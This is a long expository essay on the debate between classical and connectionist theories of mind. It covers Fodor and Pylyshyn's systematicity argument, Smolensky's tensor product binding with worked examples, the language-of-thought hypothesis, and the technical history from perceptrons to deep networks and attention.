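In their view, spreading each node over many units does not help, because the parts of a distributed pattern need not stand for parts of the thought. They were also not satisfied with using separate units for each role, which Hinton and his co-authors had suggested as a way to record who does what. On that scheme, "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Adding "Bill hates Sally" gives a set of six features, and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" gives the same six. More specific features, such as "John as the lover of Mary", would tell the two apart, but with 1,000 names and 100 verbs, this would take 100 million features instead of 2,100.

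### The argument

Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps. In shortened form, they are:

1. Thoughts are productive, systematic and compositional.
2. Mental states can have these properties only if they have constituents, which are parts with meanings of their own that contribute to the meaning of the whole.
3. The states of a connectionist network have parts but no constituents.
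4. Connectionist networks therefore do not describe the mind at the level of thought.

Productivity is the ability to think and understand indefinitely many things, which a finite mind can have only by building representations out of smaller ones. Nobody understands infinitely many sentences, but people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than knowledge. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections and so makes it a different machine. Rumelhart and McClelland had replied that people have trouble with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built" also puts clauses inside clauses ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat") and is easy to understand.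 But a connectionist could refuse to treat human abilities as unlimited, so Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on a weaker premise.

That premise is systematicity, the claim that anyone who can think one thought can also think structurally related thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue for it by comparing language with a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. This is because native speakers know the grammar. If a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who can form "John loves the girl" can also form "the girl loves John". Since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, anyone who can think the first thought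 must also be able to think the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals, doubting that anyone could find one able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but unable to learn the reverse.

Compositionality adds that a part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. Without it, structurally related sentences need not have related meanings, and ordinary reasoning would fail. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. A similar relation is not enough. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about how turtles compare with Ferraris.

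Inference is also systematic. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went". A classical machine applies the same operation to all three premises. A network with a separate node for each premise could easily have the connections for the first two inferences but lack the one for the third. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with arbitrary gaps of this kind "punctate", and they argue that no such minds exist but that connectionist principles permit them.

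### Explaining systematicity and displaying it

A connectionist might answer by building only networks that can represent "the girl loves John" whenever they can represent "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, but they ask why every mind has this property, and they say that merely stipulating it does not explain it.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "sees", aRb means that a sees b. The most efficient way to store such a small language is probably as a list of four unanalysed items, and a speaker with that list would never make a mistake. But if every speaker has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why, because a list without bRa would be just as good. If speakers instead form sentences by combining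 names with a relation, anyone who knows the names and the pattern can form all four.

On this reading, even a network that passed every test of systematicity would not meet the challenge until someone showed why its design and training made any other result unlikely. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that current networks with general-purpose designs neither explain systematicity nor reliably display it. They base this partly on experiments described in a later section.

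### The implementation dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists face a dilemma. A network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, but a network that has them, along with processes that respond to their structure, is a classical machine built from units and weights. Such a network would explain how the brain carries out a psychological process, but it would not be a new theory of that process. They compared this with geology, where scientists who model molecules do not deny that rocks and rivers exist. They also allowed that networks might be good accounts of a few processes that consist of statistical inference, but doubted that much of thought consists of such processes.

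Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that structure could not be what divided the two camps, because connectionists had already made many attempts to represent it in networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that any successful attempt would count as an implementation of a classical architecture.

Corbi questions whether a network would have to implement a symbol system to produce systematic thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that networks can implement symbol systems, so they accept that states with constituents can arise from states without them. Systematic thought might then arise from a network with no layer of symbols in between, and Corbi finds nothing in their paper that rules this out. This matters because the case for a language of thought is an inference to the best explanation, and a good rival explanation would weaken it. Corbi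 shows that a rival is possible, but not that one exists. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to supply one by encoding constituents in patterns of activation, though he accepted that systematicity is automatic in a symbol system and takes ingenuity to achieve in a network.

### How systematic people are

Fodor and Pylyshyn support their main premise mostly with examples that readers can check against their own experience. They also cite evidence that young children treat noun phrases the same way before and after the verb. They say only that they are "prepared to bet" that the premise holds for animals.

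Defenders of the premise also set aside apparent exceptions. Someone who knows the words "kick" and "bucket" may not know what "kick the bucket" means, but defenders treat idioms as departures from the normal pattern. They attribute the difficulty of some embedded sentences to limited memory. Both moves are reasonable, but together they make the premise hard to test unless its defenders say in advance which gaps would count against it. The argument can still hold with a weaker premise, however. Even a strong tendency for people's abilities to come in related clusters would be a remarkable coincidence if each thought were a separate item on a list.

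### Whether symbols explain it or only allow it

A symbol system can have gaps as well. In the four-sentence language, suppose that a speaker has some set of sentences in which both a and b appear somewhere. The number of possible sets depends on how the speaker represents the language:

| Representation | Possible sets of sentences |
|---|---|
| A list of unanalysed sentences | 13 |
| A grammar with one class of names for first place and another for second place | 7 |
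| A grammar with a single class of names | 1 |

A grammar with two classes might allow only a in first place but either name in second place. It would produce aRa and aRb but never bRa, and it would be as symbolic as any other grammar. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge the problem and say that symbol systems are systematic "by default", since a gap requires an extra restriction that makes the grammar more complex. They report that Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with this answer and in 2014 turned to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

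Structure therefore reduces 13 possibilities to 7, and a preference for simple grammars accounts for the remaining narrowing. That preference needs an explanation too. Fodor and Pylyshyn told connectionists that they could not just stipulate systematic minds, and by the same standard a classical theorist has to explain why brains settle on a single class of names. Evolution or learning presumably explains this, and connectionists can also look to them for reasons why networks would become systematic.

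### The language of thought today

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the language of thought without leaning on systematicity. They consider it a good argument but well-trodden ground, and they leave open whether every language-like system in the mind is fully systematic. They look instead for six properties:

- **Discrete constituents:** "square" can drop out of "pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
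- **Role-filler independence:** "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
- **Predicate–argument structure:** applying "tall" to "Mary" gives something true or false.
- **Logical operators:** there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** the representations feed automatic inferences that do not depend on spoken language.
- **Abstract content:** a symbol can mean "bottle" without specifying a shape or colour.

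A representation might have any of these alone. The hypothesis predicts that they tend to occur together, which experimenters can check.

Some of the evidence comes from vision, where one might expect the mind to use something more like pictures. Psychologists call the mental record that follows an object as it moves an "object file". People can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or the reverse. When people track several moving objects, they sometimes attribute a numeral they saw on one object to another that passed close to it. A feature that can move unchanged from one record to another behaves like a separate symbol. Infants who cannot yet speak may forget what a hidden object looks like but still keep track of it, so this separation does not depend on knowing words.

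Other evidence comes from comparing models with people. In a 2016 study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, people learned invented concepts from examples. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The models closest to human performance had built-in quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", and a full set of logical connectives. Models that relied on similarity to remembered examples did poorly. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked people to pick the odd shape out of a group. They tested French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults, who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. A model that encoded each shape as a list of geometric properties matched people better than several deep networks did.

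These results show that symbolic models remain competitive, which is most of what Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim. They do not claim that deep networks could never match the data, and they accept that the mind may also use images, associations and processes like those in deep networks. A symbolic model's good fit to the data does not settle whether the brain contains the symbols, because connectionists have always accepted that rules and symbols can summarise what a network does. The object-file results are more informative on this question, because they concern how representations separate into parts as well as which answers people give.

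In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), the psychologist Gary Lupyan disputes the evidence for the hypothesis. Lupyan examines three of the six properties (discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators) and argues that the predictions for each fit actual human thinking badly. In Lupyan's view, the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum replied to their critics in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023).

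### Whether psychology can ignore implementation

The implementation dilemma has force only if psychologists can learn little from studying an implementation. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, trace that assumption to a mistake about multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental states. If a brain and a computer could both hold the same belief, the belief is not identical with any particular type of brain state. McGrath and Russin accept this conclusion, which they call ontological autonomy, but reject the further step to methodological autonomy, the view that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying what realizes it.

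Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not any particular kind of physical object. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces, but an observer trying to work out the rules from a game could learn a lot from it. The front row of a standard set has eight identical pieces, which suggests that they all move in the same way. Psychologists are in the observer's position, because they don't know the rules of the mind and have to work them out.

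McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, someone has specified every step of a computation in advance, and the machine carries it out. In the looser sense common in cognitive science, a network implements something only partly specified, such as "compositional structure", and may do so in a way that nobody expected. A network could count as an implementation in the looser sense and still lead psychologists to revise their theory. For example, if a language model were found to use grammatical structure to produce sentences, that would support linguists' belief in such structure. Linguists could also learn which operations the model uses, and whether a learner needs a built-in bias to acquire them.

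This reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses networks as mere implementations, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were more guarded. They called the relation between levels an empirical question and agreed that it is better to understand both psychology and the brain than only one, but they expected facts about neurons to reveal very little about reasoning. They noted that a VAX, a common computer of the time, was also a network of elements that switch on and off at a threshold, yet it processed symbols one step after another. The comparison shows that a network can implement a classical machine, although psychologists don't yet know the mind's program as engineers knew the VAX's.

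## The position between them: networks that carry symbolic structure

Connectionists disagreed about how to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "implementational" connectionists accept that the mind is a symbol processor and study how a network could run one, while "radical" connectionists want to remove symbols from cognitive science. Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, took a position between the two. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have parts, but argued that a network could supply those parts without running a symbolic program.

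### The subsymbolic level

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, starts from the difference between following instructions and having a skill. A beginner in physics applies memorised rules one at a time, and a classical program describes this well. An expert often just sees the answer. Classical theorists had usually assumed that the expert applies similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that intuition, like perception and fluent speech, comes from a network whose units stand for features finer than any concept the expert could name. A concept is a pattern over many of these "subsymbols". They interact at the subsymbolic, or subconceptual, level, which lies below the concepts people use to describe their own thinking and above the level of neurons, since the units omit much of what neurons do.

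This scheme still allows for conscious rules. A network that can handle language can store a rule as a pattern of activity, retrieve it and act on it. Each use also trains the weights that lead from the problem to the answer. With enough practice, those weights produce the answer before the network can retrieve the rule.

Smolensky's central claim is that intuition can generally be described completely and precisely only at the subsymbolic level, and that symbolic theories approximate that description. Like Rumelhart and McClelland, Smolensky compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics, but he also had a working model, built with Mary Riley, that showed where such an approximation holds and where it fails.

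The model answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Others represent small combinations of changes that are physically possible. For example, if resistance rises and the current stays the same, voltage can rise but cannot fall. Ohm's law is spread over many of these combinations rather than contained in any one unit. The network settles towards the state with the greatest "harmony", a number that measures how well a state satisfies all the connections.

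Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the correct answer, as if it contained the laws of circuits. It settles the parts of the answer in nearly the same order as a program that deduces them step by step. If the question contains a contradiction, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, and with less time, its answers get gradually worse. Exact rules therefore describe its behaviour only under ideal conditions. The model shows that a network without rules can produce rule-like behaviour, but it does not show that experts think this way, because its designers supplied its knowledge by hand.

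Smolensky also used an example from Pylyshyn to show how a pattern can have parts. Subtracting the features that represent a cup without coffee from those that represent a cup with coffee leaves features such as a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell and a curved surface where the liquid meets the cup. These represent coffee as it appears in a cup, and starting with a can of coffee would leave a somewhat different pattern. Smolensky argued that the patterns have enough in common to do nearly the same job as a single symbol for coffee. The context changes the symbol itself, rather than consisting of other symbols around it as in a classical expression.

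### Binding with tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defines a general method that a network could use to record who loves whom, which subtracting patterns does not show how to do. The method treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as John and Mary, each paired with a role, such as agent or patient. Each filler and role has its own vector, a list of activations. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is a table of products, called the tensor product or, for two vectors, the outer product. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

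Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let agent be (1, 0) and patient (0, 1). In the tables below, the rows correspond to the filler's numbers and the columns to the role's:

```
John as agent     Mary as patient     John loves Mary
    1  0               0  0                1  0
    0  0       +       0  1        =       0  1

Mary as agent     John as patient     Mary loves John
    0  0               0  1                0  1
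    1  0       +       0  0        =       1  0
```

The two sentences have different tables. Adding only the vectors for John and Mary would have given (1, 1) for both. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. It would be another filler with a role of its own, which would require longer vectors.)

To find out who fills a role, the network multiplies the table by the role's vector, a step called unbinding. Each row gives one number of the answer. With the agent vector (1, 0), the results are:

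- John loves Mary: (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), which is John
- Mary loves John: (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), which is Mary

The patient vector (0, 1) gives Mary for the first sentence and John for the second.

With these simple vectors, each cell of the table is a unit for one pairing, such as John as agent. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already criticised this use of separate units for each role. But the method also works with distributed vectors. Let John and agent both be (1, 1), and Mary and patient both be (1, −1), so that every unit takes part in every pairing and no unit stands for John. The table for "John loves Mary" then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the table for "Mary loves John" has (2, 0) and (0, −2). Unbinding with the agent vector gives (2, 2), which is twice John, for the first sentence and (2, −2), which is twice Mary, for the second.

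Role vectors may also overlap. Suppose John, Mary and agent keep their original vectors but patient is (0.6, 0.8). The rows for "John loves Mary" are then (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with some of Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead cancels the patient's contribution and gives exactly (1, 0). Every role has a vector that does this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers can meet this condition for at most two roles. If a network uses more roles than its role vectors have numbers, some answers will contain a mixture of fillers.

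Adding the tables for two clauses would bring back a confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out, since the sum does not show which agent goes with which patient. Smolensky's method avoids this by repeating the binding step. The network uses the table for each clause as a filler and binds it to a role such as "first clause" or "second clause". But each further level of nesting requires more units. If every vector has ten numbers, the total grows tenfold per level, from 100 units for a single clause to 1,000 for two joined clauses, and so on.

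### Whether the constituents do any work

When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" appears on the page. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this a test for sentence-like representation, in which producing the whole must also produce its parts. The distributed tables above fail the test because John's vector does not appear in them and has to be calculated.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, based their reply to Smolensky on this difference. In a classical machine, the symbol for John is part of the expression and can cause the next step. In Smolensky's network, only the activations of the units cause anything, and a theorist infers the constituent John from them. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such constituents cause nothing and so cannot explain why thought is systematic. They also repeated the complaint that a network is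 systematic only by luck, and argued that an explanation must show that systematicity follows from the theory as a matter of law.

The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine posed a related dilemma in a commentary published with Smolensky's 1988 article. Either the constituents play no part in explaining what the network does, in which case their appearance is an accident, or the network's operations are arranged to respect them, in which case the network merely implements a symbolic process.

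Smolensky had already argued that the features shared by different coffee patterns are directly responsible for a network treating them similarly. The arithmetic of linear networks supports this, because the response to a sum of patterns is the sum of the responses to each one. "John as agent" therefore makes the same contribution to the output whoever the patient is. For the nonlinear networks most connectionists use, this holds only approximately. In later papers, Smolensky conceded that units and weights alone cause the network's behavior, but maintained that the constituents still explain what the network computes and why related abilities occur together. Physicists similarly explain the path of a thrown ball by separating its motion into horizontal and vertical components, although the ball makes only one movement.

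This is a good answer to the charge that the constituents explain nothing, but it does not show that a brain or a trained network must bind fillers to roles in this way. But the demand for a law may be too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument would rule out systematicity in every network, including one that implemented a classical machine. Because the brain is a network, the argument would also imply that human thought is not systematic. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the argument fails but holds that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute its conclusion.

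Smolensky denied that the tensor product turns a network into an implementation of a classical machine, because the classical theory requires symbolic processes as well as symbolic structures. In his scheme, a network that represents the grammatical tree of a sentence processes it through many soft constraints acting on all the units at once, rather than by applying rules one after another. The symbolic description of the result is often useful but only approximate. A network that only implemented a symbolic program might run faster and survive damage better, but it would be as brittle as the program.

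Researchers can now test whether constituents affect what a network does. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) changed a network's internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is evidence against the view that such constituents exist only in the theorist's description of the network, though a defender of the classical theory could equally take it as a sign that the network implements a classical symbol system.

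The idea of harmony also led to Optimality Theory, which Smolensky and the linguist Alan Prince introduced in 1993. It became especially influential in the study of sound patterns. In this theory, all languages share a set of constraints that can conflict, each language ranks them differently, and speakers use the form that best satisfies the ranking, even if it violates some lower-ranked constraints.

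### Symbols in the age of deep networks

Nobody designs the internal codes of a large language model by hand, the way Smolensky designed the tensor product. The success of these models has therefore prompted two opposite reactions. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (McGrath, Russin and colleagues, 2024) traces both to the assumption that deep networks contain nothing like the constructs of psychology or linguistics. Enthusiasts conclude from the networks' success that those constructs are obsolete, while sceptics conclude that the success is irrelevant to psychology.

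McGrath, Russin and colleagues reject both conclusions because recent studies suggest that researchers can describe the internal mechanisms of deep networks in the functional terms psychologists use. If so, a network could support, correct or add detail to a psychological theory. How much networks can inform psychological theory depends on how many of their mechanisms researchers can describe this way, and the argument allows for mechanisms that match no existing theory.

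Millière (2024) takes up the implementation dilemma in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*. Studies suggest that trained networks can bind values to variables, which defenders of a language of thought regard as a mark of symbol processing. But the binding is "fuzzy" because the networks use regions of their vector space that don't always work like separate memory slots, so a filler is independent of its role only to a degree. Millière concludes that the representations have real constituents but not classical ones.

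This challenges the claim that successful networks merely implement a language of thought. The hypothesis has little content if its defenders count any representation with constituents as a language of thought, but if they specify how the constituents must combine, deep networks may not meet the specification. Whether they do depends on details that researchers are still working out. A defender could reply that physical computers are also only approximately digital, but that works only if the fuzziness makes no difference to behaviour. Millière suspects that it does, because people and language models both reason better about familiar and plausible material, which is easier to explain if their processes are partly sensitive to content.

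*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) places symbolic systems at Marr's computational level, as descriptions of the problems that minds solve, and networks at his algorithmic level, as accounts of how minds solve them. For example, the argument "All flowers need water, tulips need water, so tulips are flowers" is invalid, as replacing "tulips" with "cows" shows, but it is tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. Logic specifies the correct answer, and a network that approximates logic can also explain the temptation.

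Griffiths and colleagues mainly argue that behaviour which used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer does, because networks show it too. They cite the ability to combine familiar ideas, learn quickly from a few examples and produce new sentences. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues accept that gaps remain between networks and people, and that networks have developed these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. A classical theorist can object that people created those systems, and that a theory of the mind has to explain how they could. Griffiths and colleagues reply in part that children also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems, but they acknowledge that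 a child's experience is very different from a language model's training.

These views are broadly compatible but differ on where the symbols are. Griffiths and colleagues hold that symbols belong in a description of the task, and leave open whether the network's own processes contain them. Millière finds constituents inside the network and treats their departures from classical symbols as part of the explanation of thought. McCoy and colleagues come closer to the classical theory. They report that tensor products, in which a filler keeps the same vector in every role, can replace the representations of many networks with little change in behaviour. The smaller the change, the less the departures that Millière describes can explain. But even a perfect match would be evidence only about the representations, not about the symbolic processes that the classical theory also requires.

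## Are deep networks the same kind of model? The technical line of descent and the case for a break

Several of these writers use evidence from today's networks in a dispute that began over far smaller models. That evidence is relevant only if deep networks and connectionist models are the same kind of thing. Millière thinks they are, and writes that deep networks can be seen as bringing the connectionist programme "to fruition". Given enough computing power, these networks overcome in practice many limits that critics had treated as limits of principle. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, instead see a break in connectionism around 2010, when many researchers began to use networks for a different purpose.

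Neural networks have twice gone out of favour and come back changed, which is relevant to both views. Thomas and McClelland identify three ages of research: one that began in the 1930s and 1940s, one in the 1980s and 1990s, and one that began in the mid-2000s.

### What *Perceptrons* proved and how people read it

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of simple on-off units could compute any logical function. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. A proof showed that its learning rule would find the right weights for any task such a network could do. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) examined which tasks these were.

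Exclusive-or is the best-known task that a perceptron cannot do, but *Perceptrons* also examined how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem. Papert (1988) points out in *One AI or Many?* that a small one-layer perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a picture shows one connected object or several pieces. A single break anywhere turns one object into two, so adding up the outputs of detectors that each examine a small patch cannot settle the question.

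Minsky and Papert also proved that combining easy tasks can produce a hard one. Exclusive-or is a mild case. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 comes on only for the input (1, 0), and swapping the weights makes it come on only for (0, 1). No choice of weights makes a single unit come on for exactly those two inputs. In other cases, the combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. This is a difficulty for distributed representation, in which many pieces of knowledge share the same weights. Papert complained that connectionists assumed each new type of network was free of the problem until somebody proved otherwise.

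Many people took the book to prove much more than this. Papert retells the connectionists' version of events as the story of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one building networks and the other writing programs, got on well until the US Defense Department's research agency arrived with funding. The programming sister, who was jealous, then sent Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. They brought back a pig's heart instead, meaning that their proofs concerned one-layer perceptrons and did not rule out other networks.

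Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought practical work on networks was wasting funds and effort. But more than half of the book reports surprising things that perceptrons can do. Papert blames its reception on researchers who were looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence, and so took a result about particular tasks as a judgment on networks in general. That judgment also lasted because, as Thomas and McClelland explain, researchers could describe more powerful networks with hidden units but had no algorithm for training them.

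Backpropagation supplied a learning method, and interest returned in the mid-1980s. Papert was not much impressed. One network had needed 558 sweeps through four patterns, or 2,232 presentations, to learn exclusive-or, a task that is trivial to program. Papert argued that the new demonstrations all ran on small computers and could have run in 1970. He credited the revival to cultural causes, such as the prestige of biology and a turn away from hard-edged rationalism. This explanation gives too little weight to the new learning method. But Papert and Minsky also warned that all the evidence came from toy problems and that networks "scale very badly", and for the next twenty years they seemed to be right.

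### Why networks stalled in the 1990s

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the revival of the 1980s "potent, permanent", which may be true among philosophers and psychologists. In machine learning, however, Rogers and McClelland report that excitement about multi-layer networks waned again during the 1990s. Backpropagation had led to a surge of models of simplified tasks, but for many years networks did not seem able to process real images or ordinary language. As in 1969, researchers could describe networks that were powerful enough but could not train them.

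One obstacle was the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter identified in 1991. As the error signal travels back, it picks up the sigmoid's slope, a(1 − a), as a factor at every layer. That slope is never more than 0.25 and reaches that value only when the unit is exactly half on. At an activation of 0.9 it is 0.09. In a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, the signal shrinks as follows:

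| Layers the signal has passed through | Fraction left if every unit is half on | Fraction left if every activation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| 3 | 1/64 | about 1/1,400 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | about 1/169,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,048,576 | about 1/29 billion |

The layers nearest the input therefore hardly learn. Their weights stay close to their random starting values, so they also scramble the input, which makes it harder for the later layers to find any relation between input and output. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but they tend to push units towards fully on or fully off, where the slope is close to zero.

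Networks that process a sentence one word at a time have the same trouble with distance, because each word adds another pass through the same weights. If every pass halves the error signal, less than a millionth of it reaches a word twenty steps back, and the network will have difficulty learning that the word mattered.

### The Bayesian rival

While researchers struggled to build larger networks, many cognitive scientists turned to Bayesian models to model graded and uncertain thought. A Bayesian model starts with explicit hypotheses, gives each one a prior probability, and revises these probabilities by Bayes's rule as evidence arrives. Cognitive scientists applied these models to topics that connectionists had worked on. In 2009, Naomi Feldman and colleagues used them to study the perception of speech sounds, and Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people learn the structure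 of a domain from examples, as Rumelhart had done with his semantic network.

The two approaches are mathematically close. Suppose that an animal in a bush is a bird with probability 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that birds are four times as likely as other animals to whistle. Hearing a whistle multiplies the odds by four, so the probability becomes 0.5. A logistic unit for "bird" gives the same answer if its bias is ln(1/4) = −1.39 and the weight from a "whistle" unit is ln 4 = 1.39, because the two sum to a net input of 0, which gives an activation of 0.5. A second, independent clue of equal strength raises the net input to 1.39 and the activation to 0.8, which also matches Bayes's rule. The example treats the absence of a clue as no evidence either way. The approaches are also linked historically, because Judea Pearl's work in 1982 on combining evidence from above and below drew directly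 on Rumelhart's ideas about reading.

Connectionist and Bayesian models differ in what the modeller has to specify. Some Bayesian models search for the best explicit structure, such as a tree that relates species to one another. Rogers and McClelland reply that trees, clusters and grammars only roughly fit the natural world, so it may be better to let a network learn the structure as it is. They add that Bayesian models are often built without regard to the brain, whose hardware limits the solutions it can use. They also concede that Bayesian models have the advantage of transparency. Networks are often opaque, and several long disputes arose because nobody fully understood why a model had failed.

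Rogers and McClelland cite a 2010 paper by Griffiths and other Bayesian researchers as an example of the widespread view that networks cannot learn abstract relations. Over the next 15 years, engineers learned to train deep networks, and by 2025 Griffiths and colleagues were arguing that networks showed much of the behaviour that had once seemed to require symbols (see the previous section).

### What made deep networks trainable

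Several changes ended the stall. In 2006 and 2007, a few groups that had kept working on neural networks found that they could train a deep network one layer at a time, using unlabelled data. Each layer learned to reproduce its own input, so the layers above it no longer received input scrambled by random weights.

Another change was to replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, which outputs its net input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when it is on, so an error signal can pass through ten active units without their slopes shrinking it. A unit that is off blocks the signal, but in a wide layer other units will be on.

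Large networks can also come to depend on accidental combinations of features in their training data, a weakness that dropout addresses. The method switches off a random selection of input and hidden units each time the network processes a training example. No unit can then depend on a particular other unit being active, and the network performs better on new examples.

For images, the most important change was convolution. A hidden unit connected to every point in a 100 × 100 picture needs 10,000 weights, and what it learns about an edge in one corner does not help it detect edges elsewhere. A convolutional network learns a small filter, perhaps 5 × 5 points with 25 weights, and applies it across the whole picture. It then pools the results, so it can recognise an object wherever the object appears.

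Networks needed better memory to process language. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a type of unit that can hold information unchanged for as many steps as necessary. These units helped networks relate words that were far apart, but a network built from them still had to compress everything it had read into a single pattern of fixed length.

Attention removed that bottleneck by keeping a separate pattern for each earlier word. Suppose that a network has read "The dogs near the car" and must choose between "is" and "are". The current position produces a vector called a query, and each earlier position produces a vector called a key. Multiplying the query and a key number by number and adding the results gives that position a score. Let the scores be 3 for "dogs" and 1 for "car", and ignore the other words. The network turns the scores into shares:

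share for "dogs" = e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

"Car" gets the remaining 0.12, and the network mixes information from the two positions in those proportions. Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys, so the network learns which words to draw information from. Distance between the words does not weaken the connection, and an error signal can reach "dogs" directly instead of passing back through every word in between. Attention came to public notice in 2016 with Google's translation system, which still processed words in sequence. Transformers, introduced a year later, dropped the sequential processing and relied on attention.

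Meanwhile, computing power has grown perhaps a millionfold since the early 1990s, so a calculation that now takes thirty seconds would then have taken most of a year. Large collections of images and text also became available.

Rogers and McClelland suggest that data and computing power may have been the most important developments, because every key idea they could find behind the deep networks of the time went back to the 1980s or very soon after:

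| Idea in use by 2014 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Learning from unlabelled data | Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985 |
| Copying a learned filter across an image | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 |
| Combining parts by tensor products | Smolensky, 1990 |
| Learned codes placed within a grammatical tree | Pollack, 1990 |
| Penalties for complexity | Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, 1991 |

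The table is good evidence that deep networks descend from the early designs, but weaker evidence that those designs only needed bigger computers. Rogers and McClelland wrote before attention transformed language processing, and their list omits rectified units and long short-term memory. Vanishing gradients also count against the simplest version of their suggestion. A millionfold increase in computing would, roughly, only make up for what the error signal loses over ten sigmoid layers, and many later networks are far deeper than that. Papert was right that the networks of the 1980s scaled badly, but he was wrong to expect the same of their successors.

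### Three things the new networks inherited

Deep networks took their learning method, their way of representing things and much of their training from the older models.

Backpropagation is the clearest example of continuity between connectionist models and modern deep networks. Engineers have changed the activation functions, the step sizes and the layout of the connections, but the basic procedure is the same.

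Deep networks also use distributed representations. A language model turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, and later layers revise that list based on the surrounding text. Words that occur in similar contexts acquire similar patterns, as robins and canaries did in Rumelhart's semantic network. That network learned from properties a modeller had chosen, whereas a language model learns from raw text.

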